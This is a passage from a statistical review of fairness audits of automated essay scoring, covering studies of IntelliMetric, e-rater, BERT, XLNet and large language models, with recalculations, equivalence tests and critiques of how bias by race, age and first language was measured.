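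|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-US and US English speakers | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.01 | 0.43 |
| Second-language and native speakers | +0.09 | +0.02 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Women and men | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.08 | 0.50 |
| Asian and white Americans | +0.01 | about +0.1 | about +0.09 | 0.1 |
| African and white Americans | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.41 |
| Latino and white Americans | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

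Guo concluded that the engine was fair to all six groups. Later researchers have reported this conclusion without the details. *Individual Fairness Evaluation for Automated Essay Scoring System*, for example, repeats that no group had an unfair advantage.

The study did not test for bias by age, even though its data included everyone's age. Matching on age removes age as an explanation for a gap between the groups, because it makes them similar in age. To test for age bias, Guo would have had to match older test takers with younger ones and compare their machine scores.

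A more serious problem is that the study left out records in which the engine and the reader differed by more than a point on an essay. Another person settled the mark in those cases, and Guo excluded them because the engine had less influence on the final score. That makes sense for a study of final scores, but it removes the largest errors from an audit of the engine. If IntelliMetric had marked many essays by African Americans two points too low, none of those essays would have been in the sample.

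Matching also narrows the meaning of the result. Suppose an engine penalises plain vocabulary more than human readers do, and one group has lower verbal scores. Matching on verbal score pairs that group's members with white test takers who probably lose marks for the same reason, so the gap shrinks or disappears even though the group as a whole would still lose marks.

### Rechecking the Asian–white comparison

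The study's figures for the difference between Asian and white Americans' machine scores can't all be right. The text gives the difference as 0.01, the table beside it lists averages of 5.1 and 5.0 with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.75, and the p-value is 0.1.

The p-value settles it. With 300 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about:

√(0.76² / 300 + 0.75² / 300) = 0.062

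A difference of 0.1 is 1.62 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.1, as published. A difference of 0.01 would give about 0.87. The human scores of these two groups do differ by 0.01 (4.90 and 4.89), so the most likely explanation is a copying error. The discrepancy matters because Guo then summarises the machine gaps as running from 0.01 to 0.05, which leaves out the largest one.

A 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.1 ± 1.96 × 0.062, or about −0.02 to 0.22. It includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but it also includes 0.2, the study's threshold for a meaningful difference. Because the observed gap is halfway between zero and 0.2, the data fit a gap of 0.2 in favour of Asian Americans about as well as they fit no gap.

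Guo nevertheless rejects a difference of 0.2 or more, in this comparison and the other five, because the test was not significant and had adequate power. Before a test is run, its power describes what it is likely to detect. Once the data are in, the confidence interval is a much better guide to which gaps remain plausible.

### Testing for a negligible gap

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as some margin and asks whether the data contradict this. The standard version consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the formulas, which for a margin of *m* on either side of zero are:

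*t*_L = (gap + *m*) / standard error

*t*_U = (gap − *m*) / standard error

The auditor can call the gap negligible if *t*_L is high enough and *t*_U low enough to be significant, which in large samples means above 1.645 and below −1.645. For the Asian–white comparison, with *m* = 0.2:

*t*_L = (0.1 + 0.2) / 0.062 = 4.8

*t*_U = (0.1 − 0.2) / 0.062 = −1.6

The first test easily rules out a gap of 0.2 against Asian Americans. The second doesn't quite rule out a gap of 0.2 in their favour. Its p-value is about 0.053, close enough to 0.05 that rounding in the published averages could change the result.

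The same test can be done more simply by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has a 5% significance level. The other five GMAT comparisons pass. The interval for African Americans runs from about −0.17 to 0.07, and the one for Latino Americans from about −0.10 to 0.14. So a proper test supports most of the study's conclusions about average machine scores, at least for the essays the study kept and the margin it used.

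Combining the ordinary test with an equivalence test gives four possible results. These invented audits use a margin of 0.1 points:

| Gap | 90% interval | Significant? | Within the margin? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.07 | No | Yes | Any gap is negligible |
| 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Yes | Yes | There is a gap, but it is negligible |
| 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.28 | Yes | No | The gap is large enough to matter |
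| 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 | No | No | The data can't settle the question |

An auditor who looks only at statistical significance would rightly clear the machine in the first row, but would be wrong to flag it in the second and to clear it in the last.

Auditors in other fields already test for a negligible gap. For software that reviews requests for advance approval of medical treatment, *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) tests fairness by checking whether the confidence intervals for differences in error rates fall inside a tolerance band fixed beforehand.

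### Choosing the margin

The result depends heavily on the margin, which can't be chosen on statistical grounds alone. Drug regulators have agreed to count a generic drug as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for its ratio to the original lies between 0.80 and 1.25. The closest thing to such a standard in essay scoring is the 0.10 warning level for the SMD.

Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. This would be a bad rule for fairness audits, because the fewer essays an auditor collected, the larger the bias that would count as negligible.

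It makes more sense to start from how a gap affects people. Suppose the pass mark is at the average, scores follow a bell curve, and the machine marks everyone in one group 0.1 standard deviations too low. Their pass rate falls from 50% to about 46%, so about four in every hundred fail because of the machine's error. A school or an exam board can then decide whether that is acceptable.

The next table does this for three margins. The last column shows how many matched pairs an equivalence test would need for 90% power if the true gap were zero. These numbers use the GMAT's standard deviation of 1.2 points and the study's assumption about the spread within pairs.

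| Margin in standard deviations | Margin in GMAT points | A 50% pass rate becomes | A 10% pass rate becomes | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 48.0% | 9.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 46.0% | 8.4% | about 750 |
| 0.17 (the study's margin) | 0.20 | 43.4% | 7.4% | about 270 |

For a course that admits the top 10%, the percentage-point changes are smaller but the relative losses are larger. A group scored 0.1 standard deviations lower would lose about a sixth of its places.

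Rounding reported scores to the nearest half point doesn't remove a gap, although Guo defended the 0.2 margin partly because it was smaller than the rounding error. The machine supplied half the ratings, so a gap of 0.2 in its scores moves the average final score by 0.1. Since reported scores move in steps of 0.5, roughly one person in five gets a score half a point higher or lower than they would without the gap.

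A tighter margin needs more data, but the GMAT study had plenty available, since its 600 people per comparison came from more than 100,000 records. Auditors should choose the margin before they see the results, because a margin picked afterwards can be set wide enough to make almost any gap count as negligible.

### Regression and rank tests

An auditor can instead regress scoring error on group and the other variables, using all the essays. This keeps the writers who have no match, but it assumes that the regression has the right form, for example that error changes linearly with verbal score.

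A regression can also include interactions. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* regresses scoring error on the writer's gender, whether the language model predicted that gender correctly, and the interaction between the two. The interaction shows whether the gap between male and female students changes when the model predicts gender correctly. With four equal groups, the difference between two gaps has twice the standard error of the overall gap, so detecting an interaction as large as the overall gap takes four times as many writers.

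Rank tests suit coarse scales and skewed errors. The Mann–Whitney test ranks the errors from both groups together and checks whether one group's tend to be higher. A few extreme errors can't dominate the result, but the size of the problem is also harder to see. Suppose a machine marks group A perfectly and marks one in twenty of group B's essays four points too low. The average gap is 0.2 points. In the rank test, a randomly chosen error from group A has a 52.5% chance of ranking above one from group B (counting ties as half), but this figure doesn't show that some writers lost four points.

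*Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the Friedman test, a rank test for several measurements of the same thing, to compare scoring accuracy on middle-school students' written science answers. It reported no AI bias when the training data included about 1,000 or 30,000 English learners, and possible concerns with about 200. Those sample sizes are useful guidance for developers, but a non-significant Friedman test, like any non-significant test of a difference, does not show that the gap is negligible. The study also compared the score gaps produced by humans and by the machine, which is more informative about the size of any bias. Rank tests also have equivalence versions, and the free online calculator by Tomek and colleagues includes some.

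### Many models, the same essays, repeated runs

In a crossed design, every model scores every essay, often several times. The 2026 audit by Sunkavalli is a large example, with 2,377 essays, most of them scored three times by each of 12 language models. The audit was pre-registered, meaning its hypotheses and decision rules were fixed before the main data collection. It tested how harshly and how consistently each model scored.

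On the English essays, two trained readers differed in average harshness by about 1% of the score range, while the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%. Repeated runs of the same model mostly agreed, and averaging them made its scores steadier but not much closer to the human scores.

Sunkavalli also used an equivalence test to check whether QWK stayed within 0.02 of its old value after a model upgrade. None of the five upgrades passed, but the reasons differed. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the 90% interval for the change was −0.021 to −0.001, which indicates a small drop but extends just past the margin. From Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, the interval was −0.013 to 0.030, too wide to show either a change or the lack of one.

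One technique from this audit would be valuable in a fairness audit. To keep noise in the human marks from distorting the check for score compression, Sunkavalli sorted essays by the first reader's mark, then compared the machine's scores with the marks of the second reader, whose random errors are unrelated to the first's. Compression appeared on two of four writing tasks, was absent on one and was reversed on the other. The same method would remove the false gap that arises when an auditor compares groups at equal human scores. In the earlier example, essays marked 4 deserved 4.0 in group A and 3.7 in group B. A second reader's marks would also average 4.0 and 3.7, so a perfect machine would show no error in either group.

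The audit can't show whether scoring errors differ by race or age, because neither of its essay collections includes demographic data. Repeating it on a collection that does, such as PERSUADE 2.0, would be affordable, since all 110,571 scoring requests cost about $460 in total. An auditor who did this would gain more precision by adding essays than by scoring the same essays repeatedly. Based on the variation in Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, scoring each essay three times instead of once would shrink the standard error of a group gap by only about 2%, while tripling the number of essays would shrink it by 42%.

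## The 2025 audit by race and age, and other evidence on age

In their 2025 study, Oketch and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether open language models, which anyone can download, could replace expensive closed ones. The open models were much cheaper. Scoring the ASAP essays without examples cost about $75 with Llama 3 and $2,815 with GPT-4. Fairness was one of the study's three questions, and the team found "relatively little bias" by race or age. That may well be true, but the published figures show only that a very large bias is unlikely.

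### Results by race and age

The first version, from March 2025, tested nine models. The version published in July added two more and kept the fairness results almost word for word. Both versions report fairness results for eight models, apparently GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. The newest came out in January 2025. Only the FCE essays came with information about their writers, so the fairness test left out the 12,979 ASAP essays, 84% of the total.

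Each model received the rubric and three marked examples. The team plotted each model's average error on five types of writing prompt, with separate lines for Asian and non-Asian writers and for younger and older ones. The lines nearly coincide on arguments and letters, but several models have gaps of up to 5% on commentaries and suggestions. On a 0–1 scale, 5% presumably means 0.05, or 2 marks out of 40. GPT-4 and Llama 3 have similar patterns of gaps.

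Oketch and colleagues don't state in the text which group had worse results on commentaries and suggestions. Neither version of the paper gives an F ratio, p-value, standard error or group size for race or age, so readers can't check the abstract's claim of "no significant differences".

The team also concludes that the top models show little bias when given marked examples. The fairness charts cover only the runs with examples, so it isn't clear whether the examples affected bias.

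Oketch and colleagues call the 5% gaps relatively mild in legal, practical and policy terms, but this is debatable. If we assume that the human marks have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the same scale, a gap of 0.05 is a quarter of a standard deviation, or two and a half times the usual warning level for the SMD.

### Accuracy on the FCE essays

In the March version, every model with examples had a QWK of at least 0.94, far above its correlation with the human marks. The July version all but confirms that pooling tasks with different top marks caused this. Oketch and colleagues now list the agreement on each of the eight ASAP tasks, so we can average the values and compare them with the summary table:

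| Model, with three examples | Column headed "mQWK" | Column headed "QWK" | Average over the eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.868 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| GPT-4o | 0.908 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.947 | 0.357 | 0.357 |

The team defines mQWK as the average over tasks, so the two headings are evidently swapped and the high figures are the pooled ones.

Pooling essays from tasks with different score ranges can make a useless scorer look excellent. Suppose human readers give two essays 1 and 2 on a task marked out of 3, and two others 25 and 35 on a task marked out of 60. A machine that gives every essay half the top mark would score them 1.5, 1.5, 30 and 30. Its QWK would be 0 within each task, because it can't tell a good essay from a bad one, but 0.97 across all four essays.

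The abstract describes Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 as comparable to GPT-4. That is reasonable for ASAP, but on FCE, the corpus in the fairness test, Qwen 2.5 agreed with the human marks no better than chance:

| Model, with three examples, on FCE | MAE | Average QWK over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.168 | 0.407 |
| GPT-4 | 0.171 | 0.378 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.211 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.186 | 0.326 |
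| Llama 3.1 | 0.197 | 0.289 |
| Llama 2 | 0.205 | 0.182 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.223 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.239 | −0.007 |

In 2011, Yannakoudakis and colleagues got a rank correlation of 0.77 on FCE with a feature-based engine trained on 1,141 scripts, close to the 0.79 for human examiners. The highest figure in the 2025 audit is GPT-4's 0.58. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the older engine predicted a single combined mark for a candidate's two answers, which is probably easier.

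A fairness result is hard to interpret when a model agrees with human readers only at chance level. A scorer that assigns marks at random will have the same average error for two groups whenever the human readers gave those groups the same average mark. Overlapping lines for Qwen 2.5 or DeepSeek-R1 are therefore very weak evidence about whether either model is fair.

The error figures are also inconsistent with a 0–1 scale. On that scale, no error can be larger than 1, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the mean squared error can't exceed the MAE. But Oketch and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.347 and an MAE of 0.171 for GPT-4 with examples on FCE, and a mean squared error of 3.38 for GPT-4o without examples.

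Some scores must therefore lie outside the scale. For example, a model might give 20 on a question marked out of 5, which would produce a score of 20 / 5 = 4. If the human mark was 0.7, the error would be 3.3. One such error among 60 commentaries by older writers would shift their average by 0.055, more than the largest gap in the audit.

It isn't clear whether the fairness charts include any scores like this, because the accuracy figures changed between versions. In the March version, Oketch and colleagues reported an MAE of 0.163 across both corpora for GPT-4 with examples. The July figures are 0.442 on ASAP and 0.171 on FCE, which combine to about 0.40. Since the fairness results barely changed, the charts may still be based on the earlier scores.

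### The smallest gap FCE could reveal

If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an MAE of about 0.17 suggests a standard deviation near 0.2. Under the usual sample-size formula, detecting a gap of 0.02 for a single model with 80% power then requires about 1,570 essays per group, and detecting a gap of 0.05 requires about 250 per group. FCE's 2,466 essays are too few to detect a gap of 0.02 reliably, even if they are split equally between two groups.

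An age gap would be easiest to detect in the letters, because everyone had to write one for question 1. If a fifth of the writers were 26 or older, there would be about 250 older writers and about 990 younger ones, and the estimated age gap would have a standard error of 0.014. Even if the two groups' average errors were identical, the 90% confidence interval would run from −0.023 to 0.023, so an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 (0.8 of a mark out of 40) would fail.

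The sample of suggestions is much smaller. Oketch and colleagues list suggestions only under question 2, which has 362 essays, and one version of question 5, which has 15. Both questions also included other types of writing, so at most 377 essays were suggestions. Even with 377 suggestions and writers split evenly by age, the sample would be too small to detect a gap of 0.05, which takes about 500 essays.

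A more realistic guess might be 100 suggestions, 20 of them by older writers. The standard error of the age gap would then be 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval around an observed gap of 0.05 would run from about −0.05 to 0.15.

Suggestions have some of the biggest gaps, which is unsurprising because small samples produce large gaps by chance. The similar patterns for GPT-4 and Llama 3 don't make the gaps much more convincing, because both models' errors depend on the same human marks.

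A rerun on the corrected FCE release from Cambridge University Press & Assessment could fix the problems with the scales. The release also includes the 2001 handbook with the mark schemes in force at the time. But the release still has only 1,244 scripts, so a more reliable test for small gaps would need another source of essays.

### "Disparate impact" and the four-fifths rule

Oketch and colleagues call their gaps in scoring error "disparate impact". In US discrimination law, the term refers to outcomes such as who gets hired. In 1978, federal agencies adopted guidelines for employers' selection procedures. As a rule of thumb, the agencies would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines covered race, sex and ethnic group, but not age.

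A 5% gap in scoring error doesn't mean that one group passes 95% as often as the other. Suppose two groups write equally well, and a machine marks one of them a quarter of a standard deviation too low. If the marks follow a bell curve, the pass rates are:

| Pass rate, correctly marked group | Pass rate, undermarked group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.9% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 40.1% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 6.3% | 0.63 |

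The same scoring error easily satisfies the four-fifths rule on an exam that nearly everyone passes, but clearly breaks it on a course that admits only the top tenth. To apply the rule to FCE, an auditor would have to choose a pass mark and count how many writers in each group reached it.

A scorer can also break the rule without making any scoring errors. If a machine copied the human bands in TOEFL11 exactly and only high-band writers got a place, 22% of Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers would get in, against 40% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.55.

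### Children's written answers

Evidence on age from other studies is mostly about schoolchildren. In *What is on your mind?*, Kovatchev, Smith and colleagues (2020) trained four programs to mark short answers by children in England. The questions asked why characters in stories and silent films behaved as they did, and the answers averaged ten words, much shorter than essays. Human raters scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. The best program, DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, matched the human mark 91% of the time when given both the question and the answer.

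| Age | Answers | DistilBERT matched the human mark |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 102 | 86% |
| 8 | 668 | 88% |
| 9 | 2,809 | 91% |
| 10 | 3,061 | 91% |
| 11 | 2,163 | 91% |
| 12 | 1,333 | 89% |
| 13 | 1,142 | 92% |
| 14 | 33 | 94% |

Kovatchev and colleagues conclude that younger children's answers were generally harder to score, and the difference between ages was significant in a Friedman test (p < 0.001). But each child answered 11 questions, so the 102 answers at age 7 come from about ten children and the 33 at age 14 from about three. The simplest of the four programs, also with the question included, was right 71% of the time at both age 7 and age 13.

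The p-value may also be misleading. When the team tested for differences between questions, it used 80 results from repeated training runs on the same children's answers. If it did the same for age, the tiny p-value shows that the pattern holds across programs and runs, but not that it would hold for other children.

Spelling is a plausible cause. The team examined 220 of DistilBERT's mistakes and found misspelt key words in 19% of them and grammatical errors in 11%. Running the answers through existing correction software didn't help. The team didn't examine the answers DistilBERT got right, so we don't know how common such errors were in those.

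These figures also don't show the direction of the errors. DistilBERT scored 14% of the seven-year-olds' answers incorrectly, but those scores may have been too high as often as they were too low. The corpus is public and includes each child's age, so a researcher could rerun the programs and find out.

### Speaking tests for younger and older students

Kwako (2023), in *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment*, studied a US test for students learning English, comparing grades 2–3 with grades 9–12. Software has to transcribe a spoken answer before a text-based model can score it, so Kwako first checked the software's transcripts for 1,000 students against manual ones. The error rate was the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the manual transcript. Amazon's service had an error rate of 20.5% for the younger students and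 16.5% for the older ones. The 95% confidence intervals, 18.8–22.2% and 15.0–18.0%, don't overlap.

Transcription errors don't necessarily lead to wrong marks. Kwako trained BERT models on half of a sample of 15,000 students and tested them on the rest. The table gives the correlation between two human raters and between BERT and a human rater:

| Speaking task | Grades 2–3, two humans | Grades 2–3, BERT and human | Grades 9–12, two humans | Grades 9–12, BERT and human |
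|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.793 | 0.713 | 0.920 | 0.895 |
| Medium | 0.898 | 0.861 | 0.911 | 0.910 |
| Long | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.841 | 0.885 |

BERT did worse with the younger students on all three tasks, relative to how well two humans agreed. Poorer transcripts may be part of the reason, but the two age bands took different tests, so the questions could also explain the gap.

Kwako also compared students with different first languages who did equally well in listening, reading and writing. In the human marks for speaking, the average gap between speakers of Spanish and speakers of another language was 0.20 standard deviations in grades 9–12 and about 0.11 in grades 2–3. BERT increased the gap for the older students by only 0.025, and Kwako found no significant evidence that it widened the difference between the age bands. This comparison shows whether language gaps vary with age, but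 it can't show whether a machine marks students down for their age.

The evidence on older adults is weaker still. FCE has few writers beyond their late twenties, and the other two studies include only school students, so none of the three can show whether a machine scores people in their forties or fifties too low. Testing companies with large records that include age, like those behind the GMAT study, could more easily find out.

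### Age, first language, proficiency and choice of task

Even a large and clear age gap might have little to do with age, because people of different ages often have different first languages. Kwako's sample includes every eligible speaker of nine languages other than Spanish. Among those students, Marshallese speakers make up 17% of the younger band and 28% of the older one, while the Russian speakers' share falls from 21% to 12%.

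Suppose a machine marks Marshallese speakers 0.2 points too low and everyone else correctly. Among speakers of the nine languages, the average error would be −0.033 for the younger students and −0.057 for the older ones. An auditor would find an age gap of 0.024 points, even though the machine scores speakers of each language the same way at every age.

Comparing writers with similar human marks wouldn't necessarily remove such a gap. On TOEFL essays, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* found scoring offsets linked to first language within every proficiency band. It would be better to compare younger and older speakers of the same language. FCE has the labels for this, but dividing about 1,240 writers by both age and language leaves small groups.

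Differences in proficiency can still distort comparisons by age. In Kwako's sample, Mandarin speakers in grades 2–3 scored 0.70 points above the average for their age band on the non-speaking parts of the test, on a scale roughly in standard deviations. Those in grades 9–12 scored only 0.28 above theirs. If their speaking marks followed the same pattern, score compression alone would create an age gap, because a machine with a compression slope of 0.8 would mark the younger Mandarin speakers down by 0.14 and the older ones by 0.06.

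The FCE candidates who chose to write a commentary aren't a random sample of their age group, and younger and older candidates may have had different reasons for choosing it. Because the letter was compulsory, it gives the cleanest comparison by age, as well as the largest. If a fifth of the writers were 26 or older, and the scores behind the charts are sound, any age gap on letters is probably less than about 0.03, or roughly one mark out of 40.

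## Findings on race for feature-based engines and smaller trained models

Much of the older evidence on race comes from the GRE, ETS's US graduate admissions test. In 2008 ETS began scoring the essays with an engine called e-rater alongside human readers. E-rater gave much higher marks than the readers did to writers from mainland China, and lower marks to African American writers. Neural networks trained on school essays have since shown much smaller gaps, and noise in the human marks could explain most of them.

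### e-rater on the GRE

e-rater is a feature-based engine. It measures an essay's organisation, style, grammar, spelling and vocabulary, among other things, and combines the measurements using fixed weights. Before adopting it, ETS tried it on more than 750,000 GRE essays from 2006 and 2007, each with marks from two readers. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, collect the results. Across all writers, the average machine and human marks differed by only 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations. For writers from China, however, e-rater's marks were more than half a standard deviation higher than the readers'. That is over five times the 0.10 at which ETS flags a subgroup.

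Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared human and machine scores by gender, ethnicity and country. The average scores were almost identical for most groups. There was a large gap for mainland China but not for other Asian countries, even Taiwan, whose essay writers have the same first language.

Score compression can't explain a gap this large. With a compression slope of 0.8, a group gains 0.2 standard deviations for every standard deviation its average human score falls below the overall average. To gain half a standard deviation, writers from China would have to average 2.5 standard deviations below the overall average, which would put a typical writer from China in the bottom 1%.

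Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, used statistical models and human review to look for causes of the Chinese and African American gaps. The African American gap was presumably much smaller, since Bridgeman and colleagues single out only mainland China. That gap is also less likely to come from compression, which raises the marks of any group with a below-average human score.

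The most likely causes are in how the engine adds up its features. Ramineni and Williamson found that human readers seemed to use conditional rules, while e-rater gives every feature a fixed weight. Most automated scorers use fixed weights (Barkaoui and Woodworth, 2023).

Suppose an engine gives organisation, length and grammar a weight of 30% each, and content 10%. A long, well-organised essay with thin content might score 6, 6, 3 and 2 on these, for a weighted total of 4.7, while a human reader might have a rule that such an essay can't get more than a 3. A short essay with excellent ideas might score 3, 3, 4 and 6, for a total of 3.6, though a human reader might well give it a 5.

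Wendler and Bridgeman's summary of the research lists three such problems. Compared with human readers, e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors, tended to overvalue long essays and occasionally undervalued content. Leniency on grammar and a preference for length would help someone who writes long essays in imperfect English. The preference for length would also hurt someone who makes a good argument briefly, as would undervaluing content, and this might be part of the reason for the lower marks given to African American writers. These explanations are still hypotheses, and testing them would require changing e-rater's weights and seeing whether the gaps shrink.

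Memorised text is probably another cause of the Chinese gap. Readers told Ramineni and Williamson that many writers from China used "shell text", stock sentences that fit almost any topic, especially when asked to criticise an argument. ETS trains readers to treat shell text neutrally and look for ideas beyond it. e-rater had no such training, and according to a passage of the study quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, it "may be overscoring essays with the heavy presence of shell text".

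This explanation fits the Taiwan result better than one based on grammar. Chinese speakers in Taiwan and on the mainland probably make similar mistakes in English, but they may go to different test-preparation schools and memorise different things.

In an earlier ETS experiment described by Wendler and Bridgeman, 27 people, including linguists and writing specialists, tried to trick e-rater with 63 essays. Thirty of the essays were meant to get a higher mark than they deserved, and 26 of those did. Padding an essay by repeating the same paragraphs was one of the best tricks. ETS later added a check for repetition, but such a check wouldn't catch a memorised introduction that appears once in each of a thousand essays.

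ETS dealt with the gaps on the GRE by leaving e-rater's mark out of the final score. If the engine roughly agreed with a human reader, the reader's mark stood. If they disagreed, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human marks. A biased engine could therefore affect the score only by changing which essays got a second reading. Averaging the human and machine marks would have raised the scores of writers from China by more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

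Texas gives its engine a much larger role in scoring. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes sending answers to human scorers when the engine has low confidence in its score. This helps with answers that are hard for the engine to score, but not with a group whose answers it scores too low with high confidence.

### Neural networks and the choice of measure

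Many modern engines have replaced hand-picked features with transformers, the family of neural networks that includes BERT and the models behind ChatGPT. According to *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (Ormerod, 2025), transformer-based engines are more accurate but harder to interpret, so audits of them mostly compare scores.

In *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage*, Litman, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a feature-based engine, a neural network and a hybrid of the two. The engines scored how well upper-elementary students in the US used evidence from a text. The researchers measured fairness in three ways: overall score accuracy (OSA), overall score difference (OSD) and conditional score difference (CSD). Different engines showed different types of bias by gender, race and socioeconomic status,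 so whether an engine appeared biased depended on the measure used.

African American students were the only racial group large enough for the team to test. Only 12.1% of the students identified as White, so comparing African American students with everyone else would be very different from the Black–White comparison in most American audits.

Yang and colleagues applied the same three measures to nine scoring methods from 2014 to 2020, using 20,626 PERSUADE essays on 12 writing prompts. They trained five methods on essays answering the same prompt and four on essays answering other prompts. The main paper focuses on economic status, where they found bias most often. The appendix gives the results for race, which compare White students with all others. The OSA, OSD and CSD columns below show the number of prompts, out of 12, on which the effect of race was statistically significant.

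| Method | Training essays | QWK | OSA | OSD | CSD | Average MAE difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, all features | Same prompt | 0.733 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.009 |
| SKIPFLOW-LSTM | Same prompt | 0.739 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.197 |
| CNN-LSTM-ATT | Same prompt | 0.789 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| R²BERT | Same prompt | 0.777 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.019 |
| BERT, three layers | Same prompt | 0.811 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
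| SVM, fewer features | Other prompts | 0.744 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.001 |
| Rank-SVM | Other prompts | 0.579 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.046 |
| PAES | Other prompts | 0.680 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.012 |
| TDNN | Other prompts | 0.450 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.002 |

(The SVMs, or support vector machines, work from hand-picked features. The others are neural networks, some of which use such features as well.)

With nine methods and 12 prompts, there were 108 tests of each measure. Race had a significant effect on signed error (OSD) in 14 tests, but in only 2 when the regression included the human score (CSD). At the 5% level, we would expect about five significant results by chance for each measure. Half of the 14 came from Rank-SVM and TDNN, the two least accurate methods, as we would expect from compression.

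Another six came from SKIPFLOW-LSTM, and these look like a scaling mistake. Developers often train such networks on marks squeezed into a 0–1 range. If the team forgot to convert this network's scores back before checking fairness, even a perfect scorer would give an essay with human mark *H* a score of (*H* − 1) / 5. Its apparent error would be:

(*H* − 1) / 5 − *H* = −0.8*H* − 0.2

Groups with higher human marks would then seem to have larger errors. In PERSUADE, human raters score White students about a quarter of a point higher on average than other students, which would make the MAE difference about 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, close to the 0.197 that Yang and colleagues report. The mistake would also explain why OSA and OSD are almost equal on all six prompts and why CSD detects no difference.

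### Which way the MAE difference points

Yang and colleagues define the MAE difference as the privileged group's MAE minus the other group's, so a positive value should mean larger errors for White students. They describe a positive value as bias "towards the privileged group" in their methods section, but treat it as favouring the non-privileged group in their results. The second reading fits the formula if larger errors count as a disadvantage.

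The order of subtraction may also have changed between tables. SKIPFLOW-LSTM's average difference is positive for race but negative for economic status, disability and English learner status. The privileged group has higher human marks in all four cases, so the signs should match if the scaling explanation is right.

For race, the confusion doesn't change the conclusion. Leaving out SKIPFLOW-LSTM, no method's average difference reaches 0.05 of a mark in either direction.

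### XLNet and the gap between Black and White students

Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, analyzed results for Black, Hispanic and Asian students separately instead of merging them. They trained XLNet, a transformer that can handle longer texts than BERT, on PERSUADE essays and tested it on 10,356 others. The model did well by the usual standards, with an overall QWK of 0.864 and an SMD of −0.01.

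The researchers weighted the essays so that each pair of groups they compared had the same mix of human scores. They also corrected for the number of comparisons.

XLNet scored Black students 0.07 standard deviations lower than White students with the same human marks (standard error 0.01). That is about 0.08 points on the 1–6 scale, equivalent to taking one point off one essay in twelve. Compared with White students in the same way, Hispanic students were scored 0.06 standard deviations lower and Asian students 0.07 higher. Kwako and Ormerod report significant differences only between Black and White students and between girls and boys, with girls scored 0.06 standard deviations higher.

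No gap was significant on any single prompt. The Black–White estimates ranged from −0.29 (standard error 0.06) on an essay about summer projects to +0.03 (standard error 0.10) on one about distance learning.

These results are compatible with Yang and colleagues' CSD tests, which found no race effect. Weighting XLNet's gaps by the number of students gives a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations between White and non-White students, which would explain about 0.2% of the variation in XLNet's errors. With about 1,700 essays per prompt, a test at the 5% level would detect an effect that small less than half the time.

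Kwako and Ormerod describe XLNet as magnifying the gap in human marks between Black and White students, but their result at equal human marks doesn't quite establish that. The human marks differ by about 0.26 standard deviations. If XLNet's scores rose by only 0.8 standard deviations for each standard deviation in human marks, this gap would shrink to 0.21. Adding the 0.07 gap found at equal human marks would bring it to 0.28, only 0.02 wider than the human gap.

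The researchers also tested whether a student's demographic group could be predicted from XLNet's internal state. After training XLNet to score essays, they froze the network and replaced its last layer with a simple classifier that predicted race, gender or another attribute. If the classifier succeeds, the features that XLNet uses for scoring must contain information about the group.

The classifier identified students' race poorly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement never exceeded 0.21 for identifying Black students, 0.34 for White students and 0.38 for Hispanic students. The classifier identified English learner status much better, with an agreement of 0.75 on the distance-learning essays.

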